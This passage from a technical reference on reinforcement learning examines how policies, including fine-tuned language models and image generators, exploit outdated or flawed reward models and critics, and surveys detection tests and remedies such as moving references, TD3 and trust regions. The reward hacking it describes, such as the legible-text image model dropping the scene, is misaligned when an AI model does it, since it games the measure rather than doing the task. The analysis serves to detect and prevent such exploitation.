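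The best results came from training each reward model on the judgements from all rounds so far. But by the fourth round, that reward model had four times as much data as the first, so the improvement can't all be attributed to fresher data. Training on only the latest round's judgements tests freshness better, because it keeps the amount of data constant. This did less well than using all the data, especially between 50 and 200 nats, but it still improved greatly on the first round and avoided the collapse. Fresh judgements therefore helped on their own, which is good evidence that the first policy had been exploiting an outdated reward model.

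Averaging the parameters of all the reward models so far produces an estimate that lags by design, but this did about as well as using only the newest one. Averaging the models' scores also made little difference. When the reward models had 160 million parameters, however, averaging the scores or taking the lowest one worked much better, and both methods approached the results from pooling the data.

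### Where should the policy restart?

Refitting the reward model doesn't undo what the policy learned from the old one. Wolf and colleagues compared three starting points for each new round.

| Starting point | Outcome over four rounds |
|---|---|
| The original fine-tuned model | Most robust, with the least overoptimisation |
| A point between the last start and the last policy | Steady improvement on average, but worse than the original model |
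| The last policy | Overoptimised again in round two, with average gold scores no higher than zero in rounds three and four |

The intermediate start follows the rule

new start = (1 − η) × last start + η × last policy,

which is a moving average of the policy's parameters across rounds. It couldn't rescue runs that had already overoptimised badly. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure of the third option partly to falling *entropy*, meaning that the policy's outputs had become less varied. In the summary example, a policy that writes only 80-word summaries would never sample a 50-word one, so even a perfect reward model would have no chance to reward it.

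Restarting from the original model also limits how far the policy can improve, because every round has to relearn the useful changes.

Ackermann and colleagues, by contrast, continued from the latest policy in every stage and did well, possibly because their policies had strayed less from the reference policy. They multiplied the penalty for straying by 0.05, while Wolf and colleagues used 0.0001, although the two numbers aren't directly comparable because the rewards had different scales. A policy that has not yet overoptimised is presumably safer to continue from.

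### Adapting the reward model without new judgements

Unlabelled outputs are easy to collect, since the policy produces them anyway. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) uses them to adapt a reward model. Its method, DIAL, combines human choices about one kind of text with unlabelled text of another kind. It trains the reward model to fit the human choices and to give both kinds of text similar distributions of *embeddings*, the model's internal numerical descriptions of texts. What the reward model learned about the first kind then carries over to the second if good and bad responses differ in the same way in both.

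Most of the tests involved fixed changes of subject or language. For instance, the average accuracy of reward models trained on English judgements rose from 62.1% to 66.1% on Korean, Thai and Chinese text.

After each epoch of PPO, Wu and Choudhury sampled responses from the updated policy and adapted the reward model to them. The policy had to answer harmless questions and refuse harmful ones, so they could check the true reward objectively. Over three runs, the true reward rose faster than with a fixed reward model, and the policy also did better on held-out questions. This suggests that continual adaptation can help, but faster learning alone doesn't prove that the policy trained with a fixed reward model was exploiting it.

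Wu and Choudhury also derive a bound. If the reward can change by at most K per unit of distance between texts, then

error on new text ≤ error on old text + (K/2) × distance between old and new text.

As the policy changes, the distance grows and the guarantee weakens, regardless of how recently the reward model was trained. DIAL's training reduces the distance between the texts' embeddings, but it can't change the distance between the texts themselves, and it can match the embeddings of new texts with those of the wrong old ones. In the summary example, DIAL might match the longest new summaries with the longest old ones, and so keep the mistaken preference for length. Wu and Choudhury acknowledge this kind of failure and suggest more varied unlabelled data as a partial remedy.

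### A moving reference limits speed, not distance

A fixed reference policy can prevent useful changes, so some developers let the reference follow the policy. In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) use an exponential moving average of the policy's parameters as the reference, much like a target network.

Their equations for the gap between the two policies make it possible to work out what such a reference restrains. Take a policy with a single parameter, and let d be the gap between its value and the reference's. Suppose that the reward always pushes the parameter up with slope g. For small gaps, the KL divergence is about λd²/2, where λ measures how strongly the parameter affects the outputs. With learning rate α and penalty weight β, each update moves

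the policy by αg − αβλd, and

the reference by τd.

The gap stops changing when both move at the same speed v. Setting the two expressions equal gives

d = αg/(τ + αβλ) and v = τd.

This is the lag formula from the first section, with the penalty slowing the movement. The gap d is constant, so the penalty βλd²/2 is constant too. But the policy keeps moving at speed v, so its distance from the starting model grows without limit. With a fixed reference, τ is zero, so v is zero and the policy stops at distance g/(βλ).

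For example, let αg = 1, αβλ = 0.04 and τ = 0.01.

| Updates | Distance from start, fixed reference | Gap to moving reference | Distance from start, moving reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24.6 | 19.9 | 35.9 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 20 | 216 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 20 | 2,016 |

With the moving reference, the gap settles at 20 instead of 25, so a developer who watched only the penalty would see a lower number even though the policy would end up about 80 times as far from where it started.

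Slow drift is also cheap. Covering a distance D at speed v takes D/v updates, each with a gap of v/τ, so the penalties add up to

(D/v) × βλ(v/τ)²/2 = βλDv/(2τ²).

Halving the speed halves the total. A policy that moves slowly enough can therefore reach any distance at almost no cost.

In practice, the slope g changes as the policy moves. Once the policy stops, the reference catches up and the penalty vanishes, so the policy can settle only where the reward model's own slope is zero. The moving reference works as intended if that point is a real peak in quality, but if the point is an error in the reward model, the reference has only delayed the policy from reaching it.

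The same thing happens when developers replace the reference in stages, as Ackermann and colleagues do. Under a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy makes each response's probability proportional to

(its probability under the reference) × e^(R/β).

If this policy becomes the next reference and the reward model stays the same, then after n stages the factor is e^(nR/β), the same as after a single stage with a penalty n times weaker. Suppose two responses are equally good and equally likely at first, but the reward model overrates one by β. The overrated response's probability rises to 73% after one stage, 88% after two, 95% after three and 99.995% after ten.

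By this formula, moving the reference only weakens the penalty, provided each stage trains until it reaches its best policy. Ackermann and colleagues tested weaker penalties with a fixed reference and found that they helped, but less than the full method.

### Does the moving reference help in practice?

Zhang and Ba tested their method mainly where the reward is reliable. They started from group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a policy gradient algorithm with a group-mean baseline. In one experiment, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 mathematics questions with known answers. Its average score on six test sets was 43.0% before reinforcement learning, 50.3% after ordinary GRPO, and 52.8% with their method. The chance that at least one of 16 sampled answers to a question was correct also rose.

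In the second experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model learned to use a search engine to answer questions. Ordinary GRPO averaged 31.2% across seven test sets, and the moving reference raised the average to 34.8%. A more precise estimate of the KL penalty, which used the 32 most likely tokens at each position and a sample of the rest, raised it further to 42.3%, so the moving reference supplied about a third of the total gain.

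How the algorithm applied the penalty mattered at least as much. WARP, a 2024 method that also has a moving reference, scored only 10.6%. It subtracts the penalty from the reward for the whole response, so each token is also penalised for later tokens' departures from the reference. Zhang and Ba penalise each token only for its own departure.

The recommended setting moves the reference 1% of the way towards the policy every 10 steps, which did better than a fixed reference. At this rate, the starting model still makes up half of the reference after about 690 steps. If the policy drifted steadily, the reference would eventually trail it by about 1,000 steps. In a run much shorter than that, the reference would act almost like a fixed one, and the unlimited drift in the derivation would have little time to develop.

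The main experiments compare test scores. They don't track the KL divergence from the starting model, so they don't test the prediction about distance, and they don't measure exploitation. Better scores on new questions suggest that the policy made real progress, and a reward for correct answers leaves less to exploit than a learned reward model does. The results therefore support giving the policy more freedom when the reward is reliable, but they don't show how safe this is when the reward is flawed.

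### Adding a fixed reference back

Image generators provide more direct evidence. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a *diffusion model*, which produces images by gradually removing noise. The method, CRD, uses a moving reference because a fixed one becomes less useful for training as the model changes. For several images from the same prompt, CRD measures how much more likely each image is under the model than under the reference. It then trains the model so that the differences between images on this measure match the differences in their rewards.

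If the reference follows the trained model too closely, the two become almost identical and comparing them provides little information. Zhu and colleagues therefore keep two moving copies of the model. One follows quickly and generates the training images, while the other follows slowly and serves as the reference.

They also add a penalty for departing from the original pretrained model. The formula for the best policy shows why even a weak penalty of this kind changes the outcome. Let β_m be the weight on the moving reference and β_f the weight on the fixed one. Apart from a constant for each prompt, the best policy satisfies

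(β_m + β_f) log π = β_m log π_moving + β_f log π_fixed + R.

When training comes to rest, the moving reference equals π, so its terms cancel. This leaves

π proportional to π_fixed × e^(R/β_f).

The fixed reference determines where the policy ends up, and the moving one affects only its path and speed. In the one-parameter example, a fixed penalty a tenth as strong as the moving one would stop the policy at a distance of 250. CRD varies the fixed penalty with each image's reward and only approximates probabilities, so this result describes its tendency rather than its exact endpoint.

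Zhu and colleagues measured drift as the KL divergence from the pretrained model. In one comparison, they varied how quickly the reference followed the model. When the reference followed faster, the reward improved sooner, but the divergence became large and unstable. This agrees with the derivation, in which raising τ from 0.01 to 0.1 increases the policy's speed from 0.2 to 0.71.

The images also got worse. The reward measured whether software could read the text that the prompt asked for, and the model with the fast reference produced plain, legible text on flat backgrounds, without the rest of the scene. This is a clear example of a policy exploiting a narrow reward, although the evidence is a visual comparison of samples.

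For the main results, Zhu and colleagues looked for exploitation by scoring images on measures not used in training, including an automatic aesthetics rating and ImageReward, a model that predicts human preferences. The table compares methods trained to produce legible text.

| Method | Legible text | ImageReward | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.59 | 0.87 | 5.39 |
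| DiffusionNFT | 0.97 | −0.81 | 4.89 |
| AWM, without guidance | 0.97 | −0.64 | 5.22 |
| CRD | 0.92 | 0.87 | 5.33 |

DiffusionNFT and AWM, two earlier methods from the same family, scored higher than CRD on the training reward but far worse on the other measures. CRD lost a little legibility, and its ImageReward score did not change. These measures are also automatic, so they are indirect evidence of what people would think of the images.

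The table can't show how much of the difference comes from the fixed reference, because the methods also differ in their training objectives and use of guidance. For example, AWM with guidance scored 0.96 for legible text and 0.96 on ImageReward, better than CRD on both. A separate test varied the strength of the fixed penalty and the amount of guidance. Stronger penalties slowed the rise in reward but usually gave better-looking images.

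## How can such exploits be detected?

The basic sign of exploitation is an estimate that rises while the true return, measured independently, stays flat or falls. The 2018 comparison of DDPG's critic with Monte Carlo returns was a check of this kind. But noise and missing data can produce the same sign as delay, so finding the cause takes further tests. (Worked examples and derivations in this section are this reference's own unless a source is named.)

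### Measuring the true return

The return has to come from fresh runs of the current policy, not from the return curve recorded during training. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the averages in such a curve can mix episodes from several successive policies, and that these episodes include random exploration. The averages also lag. If the robot's return rises from 4 to 5, an average over its last 100 runs stays below 5 for a while, and a critic that correctly predicts 5 seems to overestimate. If the return falls, the average stays too high for a while, which hides the loss.

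*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) checks a critic at a single state by averaging the returns of many runs that start there. In a task that the policy either solves or fails, this average is the success rate. With 100 runs, its 95% margin of error is up to about 10 percentage points.

A low training error can't replace this measurement. The *Bellman error* is the gap between an estimate and the target computed from the critic's own next estimate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that this error can be zero on incomplete data while the values are wrong by any amount. For example, when the robot starts to drive too fast, the old estimates of 5 for the corridor and 4.5 for entering it still fit each other exactly, although the true values are now 3 and 2.7. Online and target networks can agree on a wrong value in the same way.

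### A collapse without delay

Kim, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Adjoint Guidance Flow*, report a clear case of the basic sign with a critic that had stopped changing. They used MolmoAct2, a pretrained model that turns camera images and a written instruction into short sequences of robot movements. In *best-of-N* selection, the model proposes N sequences and the robot carries out the one the critic scores highest. They ran 500 episodes on each of four suites of simulated tasks from LIBERO-Pro.

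| Suite | Success without selection | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 | Predicted advantage at N = 4, 8, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 75.4% | 10.4% | 2.0% | 0.6% | 0.224, 0.344, 0.446 |
| Object | 83.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.218, 0.309, 0.359 |
| Spatial | 75.8% | 5.8% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.253, 0.363, 0.438 |
| LIBERO-10 | 65.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.105, 0.137, 0.166 |

The evidence of exploitation is the collapse in success. The predicted advantage, which is the critic's score for the chosen sequence minus its average score for all N sequences, also rose. That rise proves little, because the highest of 16 scores tends to be further above average than the highest of 4 even if the critic is perfect. With normally distributed scores, the predicted advantage would grow by a factor of 1.7, and in the four suites it grew by factors of 1.6 to 2.0.

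To cause this collapse, the critic must have systematically overrated sequences that fail. If its scores had been unrelated to the actions, choosing the highest would have been the same as choosing at random, and success would have stayed near its original level. Kim and colleagues attribute the overrating to unusual sequences that the critic's training data barely covered. When they used the same critic only to nudge the model's movements, average success rose from 75.0% to 76.2%. With two other robot models, best-of-N selection changed success by between −0.4 and +1.6 points per suite.

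Lag can't explain the collapse either, because the policy and the critic were both frozen during the tests. Kim and colleagues had trained the critic with a target network that moved 0.5% of the way toward the critic per update, so unfinished learning may account for some of the critic's error. But that error was the same for every N, and only the intensity of the search for high scores changed.

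Singh (2026), in *Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering*, found a similar pattern in a task with known values, where a point on a plane takes one step towards a goal. Three of the critics had learned mainly to recognise which goals an action leads to. As the number of candidates grew, these critics' choices received higher scores but had lower true values. With 256 candidates, their choices fell short of the best candidate by 0.64 to 0.98 on average, compared with 0.57 for a random choice. A critic trained by bootstrapping fell short by only 0.08.

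### The update-rate test

Researchers can test whether delay is responsible by varying only how fast the estimate updates. They would save the policy, the critic and the stored data at one point in training, then continue from there with several values of τ, the update rate, using the same network and data each time. They would do this once with the policy frozen and once with the policy learning from the critic. They would measure the true return in fresh runs and keep those runs out of the training data.

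| Main problem | Policy frozen | Policy learning |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The error fades at every rate, but later with slow updates | The overestimate and the loss of true return grow as updates slow down |
| Noise | Estimates scatter around the right value, most widely with fast updates | The overestimate grows as updates speed up |
| Poor coverage | The error persists at every rate, or estimates diverge with fast updates | The error is largest for actions that are rare in the data, and new data on them reduces it |

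If delay causes the error, we can also use the lag formula derived earlier to predict how much the error should change. Raising τ from 0.005 to 0.05 should cut a steady lag about tenfold, from 199 updates to 19.

A difference between update rates suggests delay only if slower updates make the errors worse. Fellows and colleagues, testing Baird's counterexample, and Fujimoto and colleagues, testing Hopper, found that the estimates diverged with fast updates, which is evidence against delay as the cause. In Baird's counterexample, they diverged because the data undersample the state where the policy being evaluated always ends up.

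Comparing a frozen policy with a learning one doesn't separate the effect of the policy changing from the effect of it changing in response to the critic's errors. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019) studied overfitting by recording the sequence of value functions from one training run and retracing it with different amounts of data. To separate the two effects, researchers could similarly record a sequence of policies and play it back while training a critic at each update rate. The critic would still lag, but the policy couldn't respond to its errors. If the overestimate is larger when the policy learns from the critic than during playback, exploitation is the likely reason.

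Fu and colleagues also varied how quickly the targets updated on eight small tasks with known values. They updated every state with exact calculations, which removed sampling noise and gaps in the data. In most cases, the fastest-updating targets led to the fastest learning and the best final performance. Slower targets did slightly better only with the two smallest networks. Delay mostly slowed learning in these tests, and they concluded that moving targets alone did not cause serious instability.

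Later work on larger tasks suggests the effects may be small. In *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025), changing τ tenfold from its best value worsened data efficiency by only 19%, while a tenfold change in batch size worsened it by up to 52%. *Chunking the Critic* (2025) varied the time between copies from 20 to 10,000 updates on Walker2d and found only mild harm at the longest setting. An update-rate test would therefore need many training runs to detect a modest loss.

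Sometimes the delay comes from old data instead of a slow network. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) show in *BRACE* that, in asynchronous training of language models, a critic trained on an older policy's responses learns that policy's value. From each batch, they estimate both the gap between the two policies' average rewards and the distance between the critic's average prediction and the current policy's average reward.

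Comparing these two numbers shows how much of the error can come from delay. Suppose the older policy solves 50% of problems and the current one 40%. If delay is the only problem, the critic predicts 0.50, so both numbers are 0.10. If the critic predicts 0.70, its distance from the current policy's reward is 0.30, and delay accounts for a third of that. An average over whole responses can hide part of the problem, though, because Zhao and colleagues found the largest gap between the policies near the start of a response.

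### Auditing a moving-average reward

If the reward is r − b, where b is a moving average, an exact check is possible. As derived earlier,

sum of (r − b) = (final b − initial b)/τ.

To run the audit, the designer logs each centred reward as the training algorithm receives it, sums these rewards, and compares the total with the change in b divided by τ. In the trace below, τ = 0.25 and the robot repeatedly works for two steps, then idles for two. The average starts at 0.36 and returns to that level after each cycle.

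| Step | Reward r | Average b before the step | r − b | max(0, r − b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.36 | +0.64 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.52 | +0.48 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.64 | −0.64 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.48 | −0.48 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.36 | +0.64 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.52 | +0.48 | 0.48 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.64 | −0.64 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.48 | −0.48 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.36 | +0.64 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.52 | +0.48 | 0.48 |
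| **Total** | **6** | | **1.12** | **3.36** |

After step 10, b is 0.64, so the expected total is (0.64 − 0.36)/0.25 = 1.12. The plain scores add up to this total, while the clipped scores exceed it by 2.24, the sum of the penalties that clipping removed.

Using different rates for rises and falls also breaks the match, as does dividing by a running measure of spread. Otherwise, a mismatch suggests a bug. If the total is exactly 1 − τ times the expected one, here 0.84, the software probably updates the average before subtracting it, which only rescales the rewards.

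The audit has to process the rewards in the order they updated the average, because batches from a replay buffer repeat some rewards and skip others. If τ varies, the audit must divide each change in b by τ at that step. Naik and colleagues recommend a version of reward centering for off-policy training in which the critic's weighted prediction errors update the average, so the audit has to sum those errors instead of the centred rewards. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* also describes a variant that subtracts a number computed from the current value estimates, which leaves no running total to check.

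A reward can pass the audit and still be exploitable. If an episode ends before the average has deducted its latest rewards, the totals match, but the agent avoids those deductions.

### Looking for cycles

The robot in the trace keeps stopping and picks up 6 pieces of litter in ten steps, while one that always works picks up 10. But with clipping, the first robot scores 3.36, and the second would score only 2.42 from the same starting average.

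This behaviour appears as a cycle in the true return. The rewards repeat every 4 steps, which matches the averaging time, 1/τ, and each reward is the opposite of the one two steps later. In a longer and noisier record, the designer would compute the correlation between rewards separated by different intervals and look for a peak near 1/τ. The designer should not smooth the record first, because any four consecutive rewards here average 0.5 and the cycle would disappear.

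A cycle doesn't have to match the averaging time to raise the score. With clipping, a robot that alternates on every step scores slightly more than the one in the trace. But frequent switching often incurs penalties, and very long cycles gain little because the average catches up during each spell. Suppose τ = 0.005, the robot works and idles for equal times, and it loses one point per cycle. The highest-scoring period is then about 160 steps, fairly close to the averaging time of 200.

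The designer can also double the averaging time and retrain the policy. In this example, the best period would grow by about 60%, but a cycle with an unrelated cause might not change. The designer can also use small tests, such as the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, to check in advance whether an algorithm tends to learn to give up reward now for more later.

### What the checks can miss

An evaluator may share the errors it is supposed to find. In a simulated maze, Singh compared critics with a reference made of three separately trained value networks. The bootstrapped critic's rankings of actions had a correlation of 0.90 with the reference's, while the best of the other critics reached 0.41. But the reference had also learned by estimating values, so Singh doesn't treat it as fully independent. When the simulator carried out the chosen actions, the bootstrapped critic improved the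 return by 0.012 over a random choice, and the critic with the 0.41 correlation improved it by 0.007. The difference between the two critics was not statistically reliable.

Another option is to compare the policy's actions with those of a policy known to do well. *Behavioral Cloning Outperforms Entropy-Regularized RL* (2026) did this in a simulated cancer treatment, where soft actor-critic had drifted away from a teacher that cured the disease. In 96% of states along the teacher's path, the critic rated the drifted policy's dose above the teacher's. The paper calls this direct evidence that the critic ranked actions wrongly. However, the critic estimates the return from taking an action once and then following the current policy. The teacher's dose may yield a lower return than the drifted policy's dose if the drifted policy chooses every later dose, so the ranking should also be checked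 against simulated returns.

Those simulations can be slow. *ProAct* (2026) reports that a language model with 4 billion parameters needs 3 to 6 seconds per game step. At that speed, running 100 continuations of 20 steps one after another would take 100 to 200 minutes for a single state. ProAct instead uses a random policy, which can play over 1,000 continuations of the game 2048 in less than 3 seconds. The resulting estimate is used for training, but it measures the random policy's return, so it can't be used to detect whether the trained policy's return has fallen.

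Ordinary instability can also resemble exploitation. In *MINT* (2026), critics learned the value of a fixed policy in a maze with random outcomes. With one method, the typical error of all five critics fell to between 15 and 20 partway through training, then rose, reaching 85 and 157 in the two worst cases. No policy was learning from these critics, so none could have exploited them. *Averaged-DQN* (2016) had earlier linked instability in DQN's scores on Breakout to overestimation and to errors in fitting the targets.

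Even a cycle whose length changes with τ may only be a feedback loop between the policy and a slow estimate, like the Q-learning agent that kept switching between cooperation and defection. The cycle counts as exploitation only if the policy scores higher over the whole cycle than it would by behaving steadily, without a matching gain in true return.

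## What prevents such exploits, and at what cost?

Most established remedies reduce a critic's errors in general, or limit how far a policy can act on them. Few are aimed at lag itself. The most direct one is to let the critic learn faster than the policy changes. (Worked examples and derivations in this section are this reference's own unless a source is named.)

### Letting the critic settle first

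Suppose that each policy update shifts the true values by αm, where α is the policy's step size, and that the critic then closes a fraction β of its distance to them. By the lag formula derived earlier, the critic trails by

αm(1 − β)/β,

which is roughly m × α/β when β is small. Shrinking both step sizes together therefore leaves the lag almost unchanged. To make it disappear, α has to shrink faster than β.

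The *two-timescale* rule gives the critic a larger step size (β) than the policy (α). Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Finite-Time Analysis of Two Time-Scale Actor-Critic Methods* that the classic convergence proofs assume β/α grows without limit. The policy then hardly changes while the critic learns its value, so each policy update uses nearly current estimates. The alternative is to retrain the critic from scratch before every policy update, which Wu and colleagues consider wasteful or even impractical.

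For example, if α is t^(−0.6) and β is t^(−0.4) at step t, the ratio α/β is t^(−0.2), so the lag fades slowly. The ratio starts at 1 and is still 0.06 after a million steps, when the policy's steps have become very small.

The proofs give a rough idea of how many more samples the two-timescale algorithm needs. Let ε be the largest acceptable squared length of the return's gradient, which is zero where small policy changes no longer help. Wu and colleagues prove that the two-timescale algorithm reaches this tolerance within a number of samples proportional to ε^(−2.5), ignoring logarithmic factors. *A Small Gain Analysis of Single Timescale Actor Critic* (2022) proves a better bound, proportional to ε^(−2), when both step sizes shrink at the same rate. Making ε ten times smaller multiplies the first bound by about 316 and the second by 100. Both are upper bounds, so the difference may lie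 partly in the proofs rather than the algorithms.

The faster version also has a weaker guarantee. In *Improving Sample Complexity of Critic-Actor Algorithms*, Panda and Bhatnagar (2025) cite earlier work showing that it has not been proved to remain stable in the long run with probability 1. They keep the two timescales but reverse them, so the critic changes more slowly than the policy, and prove a sample complexity bound of ε^(−2).

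A slow critic can work because the policy has time to adapt fully to the current critic before the critic changes, so the algorithm approximates repeated Bellman steps. As with a delayed target network in the tabular case, the lag can mislead the policy during training without changing the final result. Both papers' proofs assume a linear critic, so neither covers deep networks.

### Three changes in TD3

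Fujimoto and colleagues brought a simple form of the two-timescale idea to deep networks in 2018. Their algorithm, twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3), makes three changes to DDPG. It trains two critics towards the same target,

y = r + γ × min(Q′₁(s′, ã), Q′₂(s′, ã)), with ã = π′(s′) + noise,

where Q′₁ and Q′₂ are the critics' target networks and π′ is a delayed copy of the policy. It also updates the policy less often than the critics.

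**The minimum of two critics.** In the earlier example with errors of +1 or −1, the critic overrated the chosen route by 0.5 on average. If a second critic has independent errors of the same size, the smaller of the two estimates for that route averages 4.125, which is 0.25 below the 4.375 the robot earns. Fujimoto and colleagues prefer underestimates because the policy tends to avoid underrated actions, so the values of those actions spread less through later updates.

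The minimum helps only where the critics' estimates differ. If both target networks still assign the corridor a value of 5 after the robot has started driving too fast, their minimum is also 5. Fujimoto and colleagues acknowledge that the critics are not fully independent, since both critics use the same training targets and replay buffer.

**Delayed policy updates.** TD3 updates the policy once for every two critic updates. Fujimoto and colleagues expected a longer delay to reduce errors further but worried that too few policy updates would severely impair learning.

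This delay does little to reduce the target network's lag, because TD3 updates the target networks only when it updates the policy. With τ = 0.005, a target network that follows a steady drift still trails by 199 policy updates, as it would in DDPG. The delay does give the critics more time to fit their targets, so it reduces the fitting error in the earlier breakdown of a critic's error, but not the lag gap.

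Adding noise to the target action averages the critic's estimates over nearby actions, so a narrow false peak counts for less. The noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2 and cut off at ±0.5. For a one-dimensional action, suppose the target action is in the middle of a false peak 1 point high and 0.1 wide. The noisy action lands on the peak only about 20% of the time, so the peak adds 0.2 to the average target instead of 1. The noise would shrink a genuine peak of the same shape just as much, and it would not correct an outdated value that affects all nearby actions equally.

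The 2018 experiments tested each change by removing it from the full algorithm. The scores are average returns late in training, over ten runs of a million steps each.

| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| Without the minimum | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| Without the policy delay | 9,591 | 2,407 | 4,696 | 3,754 |
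| Without the noise | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |
| Without all three | 8,401 | 1,062 | 2,362 | 564 |

Taking the minimum of the two value estimates had the largest effect, especially on Ant, a four-legged robot. Removing the policy delay left HalfCheetah's score essentially unchanged and lowered Hopper's by 27%. The smaller differences may be due to chance, since the peak score on Ant had a standard deviation of about 1,000 between runs.

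### When pessimism holds learning back

The same experiments gave an early sign that taking the minimum can hurt performance. Adding only that one of the three changes raised Ant's score from 564 to 3,819 but lowered HalfCheetah's from 8,401 to 6,470.

Later work found clearer harm from taking the minimum of the critics' estimates. In the earlier experiments with small actors, for example, replacing the minimum raised the critics' low values and often restored performance. To check whether poor data caused the drop in performance, Mastikhina and colleagues trained full-sized actors on data collected by smaller ones. The smaller the actor that collected the data, the worse the full-sized actor did. Excessive pessimism can therefore leave an agent without the experience it needs to correct its estimates.

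Low value estimates may not be the whole explanation, though, because several ways of regularising the critic also raised the estimates but barely improved performance. Most of these tests used one algorithm with its default settings, so they don't show that using the minimum is a poor choice in general.

The best policy delay also seems to depend on the rest of the algorithm. *Improving Policy Exploitation in Online Reinforcement Learning with Instant Retrospect Action* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents IRA, a method that finds the ten stored past actions closest to the policy's current choice and pulls the policy towards the one with the highest estimated value. With IRA, updating the policy at every step worked better than at every second step on Hopper, Walker2d and Ant but worse on HalfCheetah, nearly the reverse of the 2018 pattern.

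Gao and colleagues also measured the value estimates of TD3 without its policy delay and found an overestimate that grew throughout training. IRA's estimates stayed close to the true values. But the comparison didn't include ordinary TD3, so it is unclear how much of the growth the delay would have prevented. A potential weakness of IRA is that it ranks stored actions using the target networks, so outdated values can influence the policy directly. In TD3, they influence it only through the online critic.

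### Limiting how far the policy can follow

A *trust region* limits how far one policy may move from another. This caps the damage a given critic error can do, but it doesn't make the critic more accurate.

Suppose the critic's estimates in some state are off by at most ε, and let δ be the largest change a policy update makes to the probability of any set of actions. The critic's score for the policy in that state can then rise by at most 2εδ more than the true value does, which is 0.2 when ε = 1 and δ = 0.1. Most methods limit the KL divergence instead, which keeps δ to at most √(KL/2) by Pinsker's inequality. A limit of 0.02 nats therefore keeps δ to at most 0.1. For a limit of 2 nats or more, this formula gives no useful bound, because δ can never exceed 1.

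The effect of a limit on policy change depends on which policy the change is measured from. PPO limits each change relative to a recent policy, which slows the policy's changes and gives the critic more time to update its estimates. A limit relative to a fixed policy, such as the reference policies used for language models and image generators, also caps how far the policy can move in total.

Dong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching*, analyse policies that start from a pretrained policy and favour actions with high estimated values:

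new probability proportional to pretrained probability × e^(βQ).

Here β sets how strongly the policy follows the critic. Their lemma compares the policy built from the true values with the one built from a critic whose estimates are all within ε of them. The two policies satisfy

KL ≤ 2βε and δ ≤ ½(e^(2βε) − 1).

The proof uses the fact that an error of ε in Q changes e^(βQ) by a factor of at most e^(βε). Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 contributes at most the same factor again, so no action's probability can change by more than a factor of e^(2βε).

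For example, suppose ε is 0.1 and all actions are equally good. The pretrained policy chooses one of them 0.1% of the time. The critic's value estimate is 0.1 too high for this action and 0.1 too low for all the others.

| β | Lemma's limit on KL | Lemma's limit on δ | Largest δ that can occur | Overrated action's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.12% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.18% |
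| 10 | 2 | 3.2 | 0.46 | 0.73% |
| 30 | 6 | 201 | 0.91 | 29% |

The largest δ that can actually occur is tanh(βε/2), which at first grows in proportion to βε and then levels off. Dong and colleagues describe the effect as exponential amplification of critic errors, but the lemma gives only upper limits, and the limit on δ exceeds 1 once βε passes about 0.55. The odds of a single rare action can still grow exponentially, as in the last column, and this is a serious risk because critics usually have the least data about rare actions.

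The lemma covers errors from any source, including lag. When the robot drives too fast, an outdated critic values the workshop route at 4.5 instead of 2.7, while the kitchen is worth 4. Suppose the pretrained policy takes each route half the time, for an average return of 3.35. With β = 3 and the outdated critic, the new policy takes the workshop route 82% of the time and earns 2.94. With a correct critic, it would take that route 2% of the time and earn 3.97. A smaller β reduces both the harm from a bad critic and the benefit of a good one. With β = 0.1, the return is 3.33 with the outdated critic and 3.39 with a correct one.

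### An adjustable limit

Dong and colleagues therefore adjust the strength of the restraint during training. Their method, TRQAM, fine-tunes *flow policies*, which turn random noise into an action over several steps. It measures the KL divergence between the tuned and pretrained policies over the whole path from noise to action, which is at least as large as the divergence between the final actions. A weight λ controls how strongly the method holds the policy back, and after each update

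new λ = max(0, old λ + 0.01 × (average KL − budget)).

If the policy exceeds the budget, λ rises and pulls it back. The average KL is a moving average with τ = 0.1, so it lags a steady rise by nine updates, which is a small delay in a run of a million updates.

The main experiments used 50 simulated navigation and manipulation tasks from the OGBench benchmark, with eight seeds each. After a million training steps on recorded data, TRQAM succeeded 68% of the time. The best of six other methods reached 46%, and QAM, the fixed-strength method that TRQAM builds on, reached 35%. On a task in which a robot arm moves a can, QAM's training loss exceeded 10²⁰ and its success rate fell from over 80% to near zero, while TRQAM remained stable.

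How a method applies the limit also mattered. An adaptive KL penalty added to QAM's training loss avoided the collapse, but on two robot-arm tasks the divergence still drifted above the budget and success declined. TRQAM, which builds λ into the process that generates actions, kept the divergence close to the budget.

The main drawback is that the budget can also block useful changes. Dong and colleagues chose the budget separately for each of the ten task families, from values between 0.5 and 4. A tight budget worked best in most families, but performance on one family of puzzles kept improving as the budget grew. In the largest maze, a budget of 0.5 made learning slow once the agent began to collect its own data, so they raised it to 3. The method also depends on a pretrained policy that already behaves sensibly.

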